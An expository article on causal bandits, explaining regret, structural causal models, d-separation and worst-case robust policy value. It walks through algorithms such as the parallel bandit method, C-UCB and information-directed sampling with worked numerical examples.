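# Causal bandits and robustness to distribution shift: two goals for causal knowledge in sequential decisions

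## What are the two goals?

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among actions in which the learner sees only the reward of the action it took. The name comes from slot machines, once nicknamed one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of them has to spend coins to find out which one pays best. Clinical trials, advertising and crop experiments have the same form, and statisticians have worked on the problem since the 1930s. From about 2015, researchers began to give the learner causal knowledge as well, meaning knowledge of which variables affect which others. Some used it to find a good action with fewer trials. Others used it to find a rule for acting that still works when circumstances change, such as when one hospital adopts a treatment rule developed at another. The two goals have different measures of success but use the same definitions.

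### Arms, regret and policies

*Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) introduced the causal version of the problem with a farmer who wants a better crop. She knows that only temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture affect the yield, but she does not know how they combine. Each season she has the time and money to control at most one of them. She can set the temperature with shade or heat lamps, add or remove the nutrient through her choice of fertilizer, or keep the soil wet or dry with irrigation or rain-proof covers. The variables she doesn't control vary with the weather, and at the end of the season she has a record of all three variables and of the crop. She has a limited number of seasons to find the single best intervention.

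Each action she can take is an arm. Three variables with two settings each make six arms, and leaving everything alone makes a seventh. In each round (here, a season) she picks one arm and receives a reward Y, which is 1 for a good crop and 0 for a failed one. Each arm a has an expected reward μ_a, which she does not know, and μ_max is the largest of these. A season spent on irrigation gives her no direct evidence about what the heat lamps would have done that year, so she has to spend a season using an arm to learn about it.

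There are two standard ways to score her. Cumulative regret is the reward lost over all T rounds compared with always taking the best arm:

cumulative regret = T × μ_max − (E[Y_1] + E[Y_2] + … + E[Y_T])

Here E stands for the expected value and Y_t for the reward in round t. Simple regret ignores what happened during the trials and looks only at the arm â that the learner recommends once they are over:

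simple regret = μ_max − E[μ_â]

Suppose irrigation gives a good crop with probability 0.7 and every other arm with probability 0.5. A farmer who tries all seven arms for four seasons each spends 24 seasons on inferior arms and loses an expected 0.2 good crops in each, so her cumulative regret is 4.8 crops. If she then recommends the wrong arm three times in ten, her simple regret is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 crops.

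The choice of score depends on how much losses during the trials matter. Lattimore and colleagues chose simple regret because it suits drug and policy testing, where a fixed experimental budget precedes a lasting decision. Cumulative regret makes more sense when the results of the trials themselves matter most, as when a patient is treated in each round. Low cumulative regret does not guarantee low simple regret, because a learner designed to limit losses along the way soon stops using arms that look poor, so its estimates of them remain less certain.

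The farmer reads her thermometer and moisture gauge after she has made her choice. If she could read them first, the readings would be a context, and she would face a contextual bandit, which is a bandit problem in which the learner sees some variables before it chooses. She would then need a policy, a rule that maps what the learner observes to an action. A policy π may also be random, giving each action a probability. Its value V(π) is the expected reward when the learner follows it. Regret in a contextual bandit is relative to the best policy rather than the best single arm.

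### Seeing and doing

A structural causal model (SCM) represents causal knowledge formally. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) defines an SCM by four parts: a set of observed variables, a set of background variables determined outside the model, a function for each observed variable that computes it from its causes, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The model generates one round of data by drawing the background variables from this distribution and then evaluating the functions in order, causes before effects.

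Their example is a clinic with two treatments, X = 0 and X = 1, and an outcome Y that equals 1 if the patient recovers. The one background variable, U, is the patient's age on a scale from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The two functions are

X = 1 if U < 0.8, and otherwise 0

Y = 1 if U < 0.4 − ηX, and otherwise 0

where η is some number between 0 and 0.4. In words, the doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else, younger patients recover more easily, and treatment 1 lowers the age up to which a patient recovers.

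Suppose η = 0.2. A quarter of the patients who received treatment 1 recovered (those with U below 0.2, out of those with U below 0.8). None of the patients who received treatment 0 recovered, because it went only to the oldest patients, who would not have recovered on either treatment. To an analyst who has the clinic's records without the ages, treatment 1 looks better.

To find a treatment's effect, one has to change the model. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves everything else unchanged, including the distribution of ages. Under do(X = 0), everyone younger than 0.4 recovers, which is 40% of patients. Under do(X = 1), only 20% recover, which reverses the earlier ranking. P(Y | X = x) describes the patients who received x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) describes the whole population if everyone received it. The two differ here because age influenced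 both the prescription and the recovery. An unobserved variable that affects two or more observed ones in this way is a hidden confounder.

The gap can also mislead a learner without reversing any ranking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a casino with two machines, where two hidden factors drive both the gambler's natural choice of machine and the payout. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. If someone else assigns the machine, they win 30% of the time on either one. A learner that compares only the machines' average win rates finds a tie, even though one machine is better for a gambler with a given inclination. Because the learner keeps making the same mistake, its cumulative regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

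A bandit learner acts, so it estimates interventional quantities from its own trials. In a causal bandit, each arm is defined as an intervention that sets chosen variables to chosen values, and its expected reward is μ_a = E[Y | do(X = x)]. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) accordingly say in *Causal Machine Learning* that reinforcement learning, the wider field that includes bandits, is already causal. The distinction between observation and intervention starts to matter when the learner uses records of what happened when it was not in control, like those of the clinic, to reduce the number of trials. This requires knowing when observations can substitute for interventions.

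### Causal graphs and d-separation

The learner is not given a full SCM, which would let it work out the best arm without any trials. Researchers more often assume it has a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. A double-headed arrow is usually drawn between two variables that share a hidden input. The clinic's graph therefore has both an ordinary arrow from X to Y and a double-headed arrow between them.

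A graph contains far less information than an SCM. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) illustrate this with the same clinic in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. Changing the minus sign in the recovery function to a plus makes treatment 1 the better one but leaves the graph unchanged. The graph therefore cannot determine which treatment is best, and somebody still has to run trials. A graph's information lies mostly in its missing arrows, because an arrow means only that one variable may affect another, while a missing arrow rules the effect out.

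Missing arrows have consequences that one can check in data, and d-separation is the rule for reading them off. Take a graph with four variables: age Z, treatment X, blood pressure W and recovery Y. Age affects both treatment and recovery, treatment affects blood pressure, and blood pressure affects recovery. Two paths connect treatment with recovery:

X ← Z → Y

X → W → Y

Whether a path carries statistical association depends on which variables the analyst knows and on whether the path has a collider, a variable where two arrowheads meet. Knowing any variable on the path that is not a collider blocks the path. A collider also blocks it, unless the analyst knows the collider or something it affects, directly or indirectly. A set of known variables d-separates X from Y if every path between them is blocked. In the example, neither path has a collider, so Z and W together d-separate treatment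 from recovery. Knowing only Z leaves open the second path, which is the treatment's actual effect. Knowing only W leaves open the first path, which makes the clinic's records misleading.

Colliders are less intuitive. The farmer's crop is a collider because temperature and moisture both affect it (temperature → crop ← moisture). If temperature and moisture are independent, a warm season is no more likely to be wet than a cool one. But among seasons in which the crop failed, the two are related, because if the moisture was ideal, the temperature is more likely to have been the problem.

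If a set of variables d-separates X from Y in the graph, then X and Y are independent given that set in every distribution the graph allows. If it does not, they are dependent in at least one such distribution. The independence guarantee makes a graph useful to a learner with little data so far. For example, nothing in the farmer's graph affects both an input and the crop, so the crop has the same distribution whether she observes an input at some value or sets it to that value. She can therefore learn about her arms even in seasons when she does not intervene. This case is known as the parallel bandit.

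### Environments and the robust value

So far, all rounds have shared a single SCM. Lattimore and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of a causal bandit, in which the learner repeatedly intervenes on "a fixed causal model". An environment is a setting with its own data-generating process, such as one hospital or one continent. A distribution shift is a difference between the data-generating processes of the training and deployment environments.

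Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, put several environments into one family of SCMs. In their notation X is the observed context, U the hidden part of the context and A the action (in the clinic, X was the action). With Y again for the reward, and leaving out the random noise that enters each line, the family looks like this:

U = s(X)

X = h_e(X, U)

A = g_π(X)

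Y = f(X, U, A)

The environment label e appears only in the second line, and the policy label π only in the third. Bareinboim and colleagues treat a policy as an intervention too, one that replaces whatever used to determine the action with the learner's own rule. A new environment and a new policy are then the same kind of operation, since each replaces part of the model, but the learner controls only the policy. The setup allows environments to differ in how the observed context comes about, but requires the reward to depend on context, hidden factors and action in the same way everywhere. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because if everything could change at once, data from old environments would be no guide to a new one. In the medical application that Saengkyongam and colleagues study, the action is a drug dose, the observed context is a set of patient features, the hidden factors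 are genetic, and the environment is roughly the continent where the data come from.

To judge a policy across a set of environments ℰ they take the worst case. The robust value of π is its expected reward in the environment of ℰ where it does worst:

V_ℰ(π) = inf over e in ℰ of E_{π,e}[Y]

The infimum, inf, is the minimum when ℰ is finite. It also covers infinite sets in which rewards approach a lower limit without reaching it.

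In one of their examples, a hidden variable U averages zero. The learner sees X1, which equals γ_e × U plus noise, and a second variable X2. Action 0 gives a reward of X2 + U and action 1 gives X2 − U, so action 0 is better exactly when U is positive, and the learner can only infer U's sign from X1. In the training environment γ_e is 1, so the data support taking action 0 when X1 is positive and action 1 when it is negative. In the test environment γ_e is −1, so X1 tends to have the opposite sign to U and the same policy tends to choose the worse action.

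The size of the harm depends on the distributions. If U and the noise in X1 are both standard normal and X2 averages zero, the policy that follows the clue earns an average of 0.80 × γ_e / √(γ_e² + 1) per round, which is 0.56 in training and −0.56 in the test. A policy that ignores X1 and always takes action 0 earns zero in both. Over these two environments, the robust value is −0.56 for the first policy and 0 for the second, so the second is better by this measure.

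The first policy wins if the test environment is replaced with a milder one in which γ_e is 0.5. The clue is weaker there but still points the right way, and the policy earns 0.36 in its worst environment. A robust value is therefore meaningful only for a stated set of environments, and much of the argument over methods is about which set to choose.

The set can also contain possible distributions instead of actual places. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (Avery, Pendse and Jensen, 2025) applies the same worst-case formula to such a set. In its example, a hospital analyst knows that high LDL cholesterol raises the risk of a cardiovascular event, but not by how much. She looks for the prescribing policy that does best under the least favorable mechanism she considers plausible. Her uncertainty may come from a shift between places or periods,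 or from measurement error in a single place.

### The two objectives side by side

For the first goal, a learner in one environment has T trials and tries to make its regret, simple or cumulative, as small as possible. For the second, it has data from some environments and tries to find

the policy π that maximizes V_ℰ(π)

where ℰ also includes environments it has never seen.

In the first problem, trials are scarce, and theorems give the rate at which regret falls as the number of trials T grows. An ordinary bandit algorithm that explores every arm would eventually find the best one, so causal knowledge is useful because it helps the learner find that arm in fewer trials. In the second problem, more data of the same kind may not help at all. In the last example, a million more rounds from the training environment would only make the learner more confident in the policy that fails in the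 test. Here causal knowledge has to supply a reason to expect that something learned in one environment still holds in another.

The two scores can also rank the same policies in opposite order. In that training environment, the cautious policy, which ignores X1, gets 0.56 less reward per round than the policy that uses X1, so its cumulative regret grows as 0.56 × T. But it does better than the other policy over the pair of environments with opposite signs.

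Saengkyongam and colleagues drew this contrast in 2021 to distinguish their own framework from causal bandits. They wrote that causal bandits use causal knowledge to do better with limited data, or to guarantee lower regret, in "a single environment", whereas their own concern was shifts and how to generalize to new environments. Kaddour and colleagues repeated the distinction in almost the same words in their survey a year later, so the survey is not independent support for it. Both texts describe what researchers had been working on, and neither proves that a method for one goal must fail at the other. Later work has combined the two goals. Park and Lee, for instance, use data from other environments to reduce the number of trials a causal bandit needs in a new one.

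The term "robust" can be confusing because it has other meanings in the same literature. In *Robust Causal Bandits for Linear Models*, Yan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) call an algorithm robust if its cumulative regret stays low even when the true system departs in some rounds from the nominal model the algorithm is trying to estimate. Measurement error, misspecification or an adversary might cause such departures. Some of them are shifts over time, so this work overlaps with research on distribution shift, but it still measures performance by regret during learning, not by the worst case of a finished policy. Avery and colleagues distinguish their own work from this research for that reason.

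The "doubly robust" method of Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, is further still from robustness to distribution shift. It estimates from old records how well a new policy would do, using one model of the rewards and another of how the past policy chose its actions. The estimate is accurate if either model is good. This protects against errors in the learner's own models, but an estimate that is accurate for the hospital that supplied the records can still be badly wrong for another hospital.

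## How does a causal graph speed up learning in one environment?

A causal graph lets a learner use one trial as evidence about several arms. If the farmer leaves everything alone and the season turns out warm and wet, the harvest counts both as a trial of the heat lamps and as a trial of irrigation. Research on known graphs has mostly focused on how many trials this saves and what the learner must know in advance to benefit.

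### Observe first, then test what rarely happens

Lattimore and colleagues calculated how much the graph speeds up learning in the parallel bandit, the general form of the farmer's problem. It has N factors, each either 0 or 1. Without intervention, factor i is 1 with probability q_i, independently of the other factors. The reward is also 0 or 1, and the probability that it is 1 can depend on the factors in any way, so they can reinforce one another or cancel out. The learner can force one factor to one value or leave everything alone, which makes 2N + 1 arms. The learner knows the graph but not the probabilities q_i or how the factors affect the reward.

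Their algorithm has a budget of T rounds and aims for low simple regret:

1. Leave everything alone for T/2 rounds, and record the factors and the reward each time.
2. For each of the 2N settings (factor i at value j), average the reward over the rounds in which that setting occurred. In this graph the average is a fair estimate of the reward from forcing the setting.
3. List the settings that occurred too rarely for a good estimate, and divide the other T/2 rounds equally among the arms that force them.
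4. Recommend the arm with the highest estimated reward.

Each round in the first half gives evidence about N forced arms at once, because every factor has one value or the other. The difficulty is to decide what counts as "too rarely". If the list is long, each setting on it gets few rounds of its own. If it is short, some settings that are not on it have few observations. Lattimore and colleagues balance the two with a number they call m(q). For a whole number τ between 2 and N, let I_τ be the set of factors that have a value with probability below 1/τ. Then

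m(q) = the smallest τ for which I_τ has at most τ members

The algorithm estimates m from the first half of the rounds and lists the settings that occurred in no more than 1/m of them. Each setting not on the list therefore has at least about T/(2m) observations. The list has at most about m settings, so each of these also gets at least about T/(2m) rounds. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the simple regret is at most of order √(m/T). The exact theorem has an extra factor of √log(NT/m), because the estimates for all the arms must be accurate at the same time.

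No other algorithm can do much better in the worst case. To prove this, Lattimore and colleagues take the m factors with the rarest values and attach a small bonus ε to the rare value of one of them. Without intervention, each of these rare values occurs in at most 1/m of the rounds, and the learner can't force all m often enough to tell which one has the bonus. If ε is of order √(m/T), the learner will often fail to identify that value and incur regret ε. The upper and lower bounds therefore match up to the logarithmic factor. An algorithm that ignores the graph has to explore all 2N forced arms, and its worst-case simple regret is at least of order √(N/T).

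Take N = 100 factors. If every q_i is 0.5, no factor has a value with probability below 1/2, so I_2 is empty and m = 2. Now suppose five of the factors take the value 1 with probability only 0.01. Then I_2, I_3, I_4 and I_5 each contain those five factors, but I_5 is the first that is allowed five members, so m = 5. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the causal learner needs a fiftieth as many rounds as the other learner for the same guarantee in the balanced case, and a twentieth as many in the second case.

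With a budget of 1,000 rounds, each of the five rare settings would occur about five times in the first 500 rounds, and each setting of the balanced factors would occur about 250 times. The learner would then use the remaining 500 rounds to try each rare setting 100 times. A learner that spread the 1,000 rounds evenly over all 201 arms would try each arm about five times.

The factors don't have to be perfectly balanced. If the other 95 take the value 1 with probability 0.3, m is still 5. But if all 100 factors take the value 1 with probability 0.01, then m = 100 and the theoretical advantage is gone.

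Simulations by Lattimore and colleagues show the same pattern. They compared their algorithm with Successive Rejects, a standard method that drops the worst-looking arms in stages, and averaged the results over 10,000 runs. The causal algorithm's regret grew roughly with √m, while that of Successive Rejects did not depend on m. The causal algorithm did better for small m but worse as m approached N, because it never uses the rewards to decide which arms to try more often. It is close to optimal for the hardest reward function, but on easier ones it wastes rounds on arms that are clearly poor after a few trials. Lattimore and colleagues suggest dropping such arms during the second half, which would help in easy cases but would not improve the worst-case rate.

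### Reweighting data from other arms

In most graphs, leaving everything alone is a less efficient way to learn. Lattimore and colleagues give two small examples. In the first, N variables form a chain that leads to the reward, each variable copies the one before it, and the first is always 0 unless someone sets it:

X_1 → X_2 → … → X_N → Y

Observation alone never shows what happens when any of the variables is 1. But when a learner sets X_1 to 1, the value passes down the chain and shows the effect of setting any of the others to 1, so the most useful data about an arm in this graph can come from a different arm.

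In the other example, X_1 affects X_2, and both affect the reward. To predict the effect of setting X_2 to 1, the learner must know the reward for X_2 = 1 both when X_1 is 0 and when X_1 is 1. If X_2 always copies X_1, the combination X_1 = 0, X_2 = 1 never occurs naturally. The learner then can't evaluate the arm that sets X_2 to 1 from observation, even if X_2 = 1 is common.

Their general algorithm therefore pools the data from all arms. It uses the reward's parents, the variables with an arrow into the reward. Arms differ in how often they produce each combination z of the parents' values, but once z has occurred, the reward doesn't depend on which arm produced it, as long as no hidden confounder connects the reward with its parents. The learner can then use a round under one arm to learn about another, provided it corrects for the difference in how often the two arms produce that z.

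The correction is known as importance weighting. The learner picks arms at random, choosing arm b with probability η_b, so that overall z occurs with probability

Q(z) = Σ_b η_b P(z | b)

It then estimates the expected reward of any arm a from all T rounds:

estimate of μ_a = average over t of Y_t × P(z_t | a) / Q(z_t)

Suppose the reward has one parent, which equals 1 with probability 0.9 under arm a and 0.3 under arm b, and the learner plays the two arms equally often. The parent then equals 1 in 60% of rounds. A round where the parent is 1 counts 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times toward the estimate for a and 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 times toward the estimate for b. A round where the parent is 0 counts 0.25 times for a and 1.75 times for b. Every round contributes to both estimates, whichever arm the learner played.

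Very large weights would let a few rounds dominate an estimate, so the algorithm drops any round whose weight is above a limit. This makes the estimate slightly biased but much less erratic.

The price of the method depends on the largest average weight:

m(η) = the maximum over arms a of E_a[P(z | a) / Q(z)]

where E_a is the average when arm a is in use. In the example it is 1.375 for both arms. It would be 1 if the arms had identical effects on the parent, and 2, the number of arms, if one arm always produced a 1 and the other always a 0. Simple regret is again at most of order √(m(η)/T), up to a logarithm. The learner can find the best probabilities η by convex optimization before the first trial, and m(η) is then never more than the number of arms. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out, in the parallel bandit this general measure is at most 2m(q), which is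 not the same as being equal to m(q).

The learner can schedule all the trials in advance, which helps when experiments are hard to rearrange. But both the weights and the schedule depend on P(z | a), the probability of each combination of parent values under each arm, and the algorithm must be given these probabilities. Lattimore and colleagues call this a "somewhat limiting assumption". They suggest that the probabilities could come from earlier experiments that recorded the same variables but a different outcome, or from observational data where the graph permits it. The parallel bandit algorithm doesn't need to be given them, and in their simulations it did better than the truncated version of the general method even though it had to estimate the q_i as it went along.

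### From arms to parent settings: C-UCB and causal Thompson sampling

Neither algorithm limits losses during the trials. Lattimore and colleagues left open how to use a graph to reduce cumulative regret, and Lu, Meisami and colleagues (2019), in *Regret Analysis of Bandit Problems with Causal Background Knowledge*, gave an answer for the case in which P(z | a) is known. They start from the identity

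μ_a = Σ_z E[Y | z] P(z | a)

Since the learner knows P(z | a), the only unknowns on the right-hand side are the averages E[Y | z], one for each combination of parent values. If the reward has n parents with k values each, there are k^n of these averages, regardless of the number of arms.

Their first algorithm, C-UCB, adapts a standard bandit method called UCB, for upper confidence bound. UCB gives each arm an optimistic value, which is its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the arm accumulates trials, and then plays the arm with the highest value. This makes it try arms that either look good or are still uncertain. C-UCB keeps its optimistic values for the parent combinations instead:

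UCB_z = average reward when z occurred + √(2 log(1/δ) / T_z)

where T_z is the number of times z has occurred (or 1, if it never has), and δ is a small error probability, which they set to 1/T². The value of an arm follows from the identity:

UCB_a = Σ_z UCB_z P(z | a)

In each round the learner plays the arm with the highest UCB_a, observes z and the reward, and updates the record for that z. The update changes the values of all arms that can produce z, including arms the learner has never played.

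The regret bound follows in a few steps. With high probability, every UCB_z is at least as high as the true average it stands for. The value of the arm that the learner plays is then at least the expected reward of the best arm, so the expected loss in that round is at most

UCB_a − μ_a = Σ_z (UCB_z − E[Y | z]) P(z | a)

This is the average overestimate for the combination that is about to occur. After z has occurred s times, its overestimate is of order 1/√s, so the sum over all T_z occurrences of z is of order √T_z. The counts T_z sum to T, so the total over all k^n combinations is largest when each occurs T/k^n times. The total is then of order k^n × √(T/k^n) = √(k^n T), and the cumulative regret of C-UCB is at most of this order, up to logarithms.

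Suppose that there are N variables with k values each and that the learner may set any group of them. Each variable can be set to one of its k values or left alone, so there are (k + 1)^N interventions, and the bound for ordinary UCB is of order √((k + 1)^N T). With k = 2, n = 2 and N = 10, there are 4 parent combinations and 59,049 interventions. Over 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, the two bounds are 200 and 24,300. The second is uninformative, because with rewards between 0 and 1 the learner cannot lose more than 10,000 in 10,000 rounds. Ordinary UCB could not even try every intervention once in that time.

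Both of these are upper bounds, and a poor upper bound for UCB does not prove that UCB performs poorly, so Lu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. They construct a problem with N two-valued variables, only one of which affects the reward, and show that ordinary UCB's regret is at least of order √(3^N) × T^(1/2 − ε) for any small ε > 0. The result extends to a broad class of standard algorithms. It cannot apply to C-UCB, which performs well only when the graph and probabilities it receives are correct.

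The comparison also depends on having many arms and few parents. In the parallel bandit with 100 factors, every factor is a parent of the reward, so there are 2^100 parent combinations but only 201 arms, and the bound for C-UCB is useless. The parallel bandit algorithm succeeds because it estimates only the average reward for each value of each factor, rather than the reward for each full combination.

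If the reward has too many parents, or they can't be observed, another set of variables can sometimes take their place. This set must d-separate the reward from the variables the learner can intervene on, and the learner must know how each arm affects the variables in the set. The number of value combinations of the set then replaces k^n in the bound.

Lu and colleagues also adapt Thompson sampling, which explores by drawing random guesses from the learner's current beliefs. Their causal version keeps a probability distribution for each E[Y | z]. In each round it draws one value from each distribution, uses these values to compute every arm's expected reward, and plays the arm with the highest result. Its regret is also of order √(k^n T), but this is Bayesian regret, which is averaged over problems drawn from the learner's prior beliefs. The bound for C-UCB holds for each problem separately.

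If the expected reward is also a linear function of d features of the parents, linear versions of both algorithms have regret of order d√T. With ten two-valued parents and one feature for each, this assumption reduces the factor in front of √T from 32 to 10. With two such parents, the factor is 2 with or without the assumption.

In their main simulation, Lu and colleagues used four variables that the learner could set to one of three values or leave alone. Each affected one of four two-valued parents, which the learner could observe but not set. This gives 256 interventions and 16 parent combinations. Within a few hundred rounds, the causal algorithms had about a third as much regret as the standard ones. When they increased the number of values per variable from two to six, which raised the number of interventions from 81 to 2,401, the standard algorithms got steadily worse while the causal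 ones stayed level.

They also raised the number of parents from two to six. The regret of the causal algorithms barely changed, although the bound allows it to grow with √(2^n). But only one parent affected the reward, so the test was easier than the worst case the bound covers.

Another experiment was based on email campaigns at Adobe. The learner could set the product, the purpose of the email and the sending time, or leave some of them open, which gave 80 possible interventions. The parents of a click were the subject line's length, the template and the sending time, with 12 possible combinations. Both causal algorithms clearly beat their ordinary counterparts over 20 simulated runs. However, the clicks came from a formula written for the experiment, and the causal algorithms were given the correct probabilities P(z | a). The experiment therefore shows how much these probabilities would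 help a company that knew them, but not whether a real company would know them.

### Learning every mechanism

*The Pareto Optimal Frontier of Adaptivity* (2024), a theoretical study of causal bandits, concludes that guarantees of this kind require knowing the true P(z | a) in general, but not in some cases. For a learner that knows these probabilities, the study also gives a regret bound that depends on the particular problem instead of the worst case. It derives the bound by treating the causal bandit as a linear bandit. The identity for μ_a makes this possible because it expresses each arm's expected reward as a weighted sum of the known probabilities P(z | a), with unknown weights E[Y | z].

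A learner without these probabilities must learn how its actions affect the parents through any variables in between. Yabe, Hatano and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Bandits with Propagating Inference*, solved this problem for simple regret. They assume a known graph of N two-valued variables without hidden confounders, and they allow any set of interventions anywhere in it. For every variable, the learner estimates a table with the probability of each value given each combination of its parents' values. From these tables it can compute the expected reward of any intervention, including ones it has never tried.

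Errors in the early tables can carry over to everything downstream. Yabe and colleagues deal with this in two phases. In the first third of the rounds, the learner goes through the variables in causal order. For each combination of parent values, it uses the tables it has so far to find the intervention most likely to produce that combination, and runs it. It sets to zero any probability too small to measure, because the relative errors in these probabilities would otherwise multiply along the paths. In the remaining rounds, it uses these rough tables to plan efficient trials, from which it estimates the final tables.

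Simple regret is then at most of order √(γ*/T), up to logarithmic factors and as long as γ* is at least N. The number γ* depends on the graph and the interventions, and is at most N × C, where C is the total number of parent combinations over all the variables. With 20 variables that have at most two parents each, C is at most 80, so γ* is at most 1,600, whereas the learner has 3^19 possible interventions, more than a billion. If no variable has more than some fixed number of parents, γ* grows at most with N². The saving depends on such a limit, since a single variable with 30 parents has about a billion parent combinations.

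*Causal Bandits with General Causal Models and Interventions* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2024) extends work on cumulative regret beyond two-valued variables and tables. Each variable in the model is an unknown function of its parents plus noise, and the function may be linear, polynomial, a neural network or any other that does not change too abruptly. The interventions can be soft, meaning they change how a variable responds to its parents instead of fixing its value. For instance, a discount makes customers more likely to buy without forcing anyone to.

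Their UCB algorithm keeps, for every variable, the set of functions that are still plausible given the data. It plays the intervention with the highest expected reward under the most favorable plausible functions. The bounds depend on two features of the graph: d, the largest number of parents of any variable, and L, the length of the longest causal path. For linear models, cumulative regret is at most of order

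K × d^L × √T × log T

apart from a factor that is close to 1 unless the graph is enormous. K measures how strongly variables can react to their parents. The exponent L comes from the compounding of errors. A mistake about one variable distorts the predictions for each variable it affects, and these distort the predictions for the next ones, until the errors reach the reward.

This bound does not depend on the number of interventions, so the learner can choose from a continuous range. It grows only logarithmically with the number of variables, N, and N matters less as T grows. An earlier bound for linear models grew with √N.

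For general models, d^L becomes d^(L − 1), multiplied by two terms that measure the complexity of the functions. One is the eluder dimension, roughly the number of observations a learner may need before it can predict a function's value at new points. The other is the covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class.

Yan and colleagues also prove that for some linear models every algorithm has regret of at least order K × d^(L/2 − 1) × √T. Together, the upper and lower bounds determine how regret grows with time, up to logarithmic factors, but not how it depends on the graph. With d = 3 and L = 4, the factor involving d and L is 81 in the upper bound and 3 in the lower one. Yan and colleagues attribute this gap to a √d difference between the bounds they compare for ordinary linear bandits, which compounds with each step along the path.

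The bound for C-UCB does not depend on path length because the learner already knows how its actions affect the reward's parents. It only has to learn how those parents affect the reward, so no errors can build up along the path to them. The obvious sources of such knowledge are earlier experiments and established science. A simulator that needs little compute can also reduce the number of trials that need a lot. In *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025) first tried lockdowns in a coarse epidemic model, which left fewer arms for UCB to test in a detailed one.

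### Choosing trials for their information

In all these algorithms, exploration is a by-product of optimism, random draws or a fixed schedule. In *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits*, Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi (2026) instead calculate how much each trial would reveal about which arm is best. Their learner knows the graph, which has no hidden confounders, but not P(z | a) or any other probability in the model. It may see a context before it acts, and it cannot control some variables, such as a patient's age or genes.

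As in the work of Yabe and colleagues, the learner's task is to fill in a probability table for each variable. It begins with a prior distribution over each row and updates the row by counting what happens. If an action sets a variable, the learner does not update that variable's own table in that round, because a forced value is no evidence of how the variable behaves when left alone. The other tables still benefit. Suppose that age affects both the choice of treatment and recovery. The expected result of giving everyone treatment 1 is

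P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | X = 1, Z = z) P(Z = z)

where Z is age. Every round improves the estimate of P(Z = z), whichever treatment the patient received. And a round in which the doctors chose treatment 1 themselves improves the estimate of P(Y = 1 | X = 1, Z = z) as much as one in which the learner imposed it.

Elahi and colleagues use these tables in two algorithms. Their version of causal Thompson sampling draws a complete set of tables from the learner's current beliefs and plays the arm that would be best if they were correct. Information-directed sampling (IDS), a strategy that Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2014, weighs the cost of a trial against its value. It chooses the probabilities of playing each arm so as to minimize

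(expected regret)² / (expected information about which arm is best)

Suppose that one arm has an expected regret of 0.1 and an information gain of 0.01, while another has a regret of 0.2 and a gain of 0.1. The ratios of squared regret to information gain are 1 and 0.4, so IDS favors the second arm even though its immediate expected regret is twice as large. Thompson sampling plays each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best, so it may rarely play an arm that is unlikely to be the best but would be informative.

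The same calculation also handles rare settings. If X = 0 rarely occurs naturally, observing without intervening gives little information about it, and forcing X = 0 gives much more. The parallel bandit algorithm deals with this by using a fixed split between observation and testing, whereas IDS chooses between them again in each round.

The theory does not yet show a large benefit from the graph. For both algorithms the main bound on Bayesian regret is

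√(|A| × H × T / 2)

where |A| is the number of arms and H is the entropy of the learner's initial beliefs about which arm (or, with contexts, which rule for choosing arms) is best, a measure of how uncertain they are. For IDS this assumes that the learner can compute regret and information exactly. In a graph with treatment, age and recovery and three arms, the authors estimate that the causal structure lowers H from 1.10 to 0.92. This reduces the bound by 8.7%, which is a small gain.

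The bound still depends on the number of arms because, in some causal bandits, playing one arm gives no information about the others. For example, if a single variable X with K values affects the reward, and the effect of each value is unrelated to the others, the problem is an ordinary bandit with K arms. Knowing P(z | a) would not help either, since there are as many combinations of parent values as arms. A bound that improves when mechanisms overlap would need some measure of the overlap, and Elahi and colleagues leave this to future work.

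In practice, IDS has to approximate regret and information gain from random samples of the tables. The paper also proves a bound that allows for this approximation, but the bound can be too loose to be informative at realistic sample sizes. With 1,000 samples and three arms, the guaranteed margin of error for the information gain is 1.39, while the gain cannot exceed 0.69. The evidence for the sampled version of IDS is therefore experimental.

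The experiments used three artificial problems, which had three, four and nine arms after the graph ruled out interventions that could never be best. Each problem had 500 independent trials of 2,000 or 5,000 rounds. Both causal algorithms had lower average regret than ordinary UCB, ordinary Thompson sampling and an older causal method that combines direct and graph-based estimates of each arm's reward. IDS had the lowest average regret. All trials of a problem used the same probabilities, so running 500 of them reduces the noise but does not show how the ranking would change with other probabilities. The problems are also far smaller, at nine arms or fewer, than those where a graph should help most.

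## Which interventions are worth trying?

A causal graph can also shorten the list of arms before the first trial. A learner that can set any subset of N binary variables has 3^N interventions to choose from. Lee and Bareinboim showed in *Structural Causal Bandits* (2018) that setting every variable in every round, which leaves 2^N arms, can exclude the best action, even though it seems to give the learner the most control. The learner may then never find that action, however many trials it runs.

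### When leaving the system alone is best

Their example has a hidden variable U, a fair coin that comes up 0 or 1, and three observed variables:

Z = 1 − U

X = Z

Y = X xor U

The xor function equals 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. The causal graph is Z → X → Y, with a double-headed arrow between Z and Y because U affects both.

If the learner leaves the system alone, X is always the opposite of U, so the reward is always 1. If it sets X to either value, X differs from U only half the time, and the expected reward falls to 0.5. Setting Z has the same effect, because X copies Z. A learner that sets both variables in every round has four arms, each with an expected reward of 0.5, so its cumulative regret grows by 0.5 every round.

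The system does better without intervention because X responds to U, which the learner can't see, and intervening on X removes that response. The same could happen in a clinic where doctors adjust a drug dose to symptoms that nobody records. Giving every patient the same dose would remove that adjustment.

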